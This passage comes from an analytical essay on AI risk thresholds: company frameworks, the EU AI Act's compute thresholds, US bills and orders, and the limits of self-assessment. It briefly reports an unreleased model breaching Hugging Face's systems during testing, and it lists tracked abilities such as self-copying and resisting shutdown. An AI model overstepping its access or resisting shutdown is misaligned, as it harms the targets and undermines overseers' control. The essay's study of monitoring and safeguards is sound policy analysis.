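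OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. By then it had isolated the model more strictly, added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and required an alignment test before its own staff could use the model. It also planned to restrict access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI stopped some work, added safeguards and then continued, which is arguably how the framework was designed to work. But outsiders had no standard, set in advance, for judging whether the safeguards were enough.

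Anthropic used to have a similar rule, under which it would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped this rule in February 2026, and one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. After crossing its AI-research threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

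These thresholds still require companies to draw a line. OpenAI's wording depends on what counts as "many" systems and how well defended a "hardened" one is, and Google DeepMind has to decide which settings are high-stakes. But the companies have decided in advance how to treat some doubtful cases. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, Anthropic counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, and Google DeepMind sets its alerts below the level that worries it. People who wrote about an AGI threshold rarely said what should happen in borderline cases. A company with a rule for such cases can act before settling whether a system has crossed the threshold, though it still has to decide how much doubt is enough.

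### Generality in law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties, backed by fines, on developers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. "Significant generality" is as vague as the terms used in the debate over AGI. Under a rough test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather don't qualify, however much computing went into them.

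The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

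The EU has partly avoided the dispute over AGI by setting a low standard for generality. Every frontier model since 2023 meets it easily, so few important cases are in doubt. Counting training operations also gives a definite answer, which no test of intelligence does. But the count is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes. If a better method cut the computing needed for a given capability to a tenth, a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train last year would take 5 × 10²⁴ this year. It would fall below the threshold but be just as dangerous. The Commission can revise the threshold, but it has to keep doing so as training methods improve.

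Biological design tools probably fall outside these rules, because they lack significant generality and don't generate language. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

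The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, has not become law. A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, since officials could probably recognize a superintelligence only after someone had built it. The bill would therefore also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so which systems it covers depends almost entirely on how those traits are worded. The magazine Reason objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would reach systems already in use. The bill's sponsors may not see that as a flaw, since the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. But if Reason is right, legislators should debate it as a bill mainly about present systems.

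### What a list leaves out

A list protects only against the dangers its writers thought of and chose to include. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the AI ability involved. The harm must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

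These conditions keep the list short enough to act on, but they exclude whole types of harm. The slow weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes would probably not meet the last condition, because each step is gradual and people could in principle reverse it.

Persuasion is a more practical example. OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for it, but the 2025 version does not. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules on model behavior and political campaigning and by investigating misuse of its products. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for the change unconvincing. Google DeepMind added its threshold for manipulation in the same year. The two companies had much the same evidence and made opposite choices, so at least one of their lists is probably wrong about persuasion.

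Capability thresholds also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A cyber threshold can show that a model is able to do this, but not whether it will do so unasked, and two equally skilled models may differ greatly in that respect. OpenAI has since tightened its alignment requirements, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

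Defenders of lists can reply that the lists are repeatedly revised. OpenAI has a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track, including long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which is close to self-sustaining AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess, and also requires developers to look for others. An AGI threshold is no better at identifying unknown dangers. It might lead people to take general precautions before they know what the specific dangers are, but only if they can agree that AGI has arrived.

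### Abilities that add up

General systems also create a problem for lists of separate limits, because they can combine abilities that each look acceptable. Suppose a model is below the limits for hacking and persuasion because it can't hack into a well-defended bank or change many people's political views. It might still talk one tired employee into sharing a password, then use that employee's access to do damage. A list of ten abilities has 45 pairs, and nobody sets a separate limit for each pair.

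OpenAI's framework covers some combinations of capabilities. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked area and can also carry out long plans without direction, OpenAI requires a separate report on how it will guard against the model acting on its own. Testers can also set complete tasks instead of testing one skill at a time. To pass Zero Energy, for example, a model must plan, experiment, program and recover from mistakes over many hours. AISI did not have to know in advance which mix of skills would be enough to pass.

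The other solution is to bring back a general measure alongside the list. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026 that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of intelligence. It suggested measuring the levels partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and called this the closest thing to a model's "IQ". This could catch combinations that nobody listed, because a model that predicts text much better than its predecessors will probably be better at many things at once. But perplexity couldn't be used to assess a tool that designs proteins, and OpenAI acknowledges that such scores don't show whether people can control a system. The company wants the first requirement to be proof that developers can monitor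 a model's behavior well enough.

### Companies as their own judges

The most serious objection to the current frameworks is that each company decides whether it has crossed its own line. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of the August report understated how much progress had sped up.

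Companies can also change their thresholds. In March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The nearest equivalent in the current policy is a model that could replace the entire research staff. In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define its next safety level, and the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before reaching the current one. Obsolete found that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having done all of this. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels work.

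Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI gave its flagship model the worst cyber rating on its scale shortly before selling access to it, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it had crossed a safety threshold. Neither announcement was obviously good for business. A company also risks lawsuits if it gives false information in a securities filing, a greater risk than it takes with a blog post about AGI.

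Outside evaluation is the usual remedy. METR has run a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Anthropic's policy now calls for external review of its risk reports. So far, the evaluators depend on the companies for access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic. Giving a government body the full evidence in confidence would address much of it.

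A company's risk thresholds bind only that company, even if it applies them honestly. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove the developer's safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests by 6 to 10 months. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If the gap stays near that size, then once a careful company's model crosses a threshold, everyone else will have less than a year to prepare before open-weight models cross it too.
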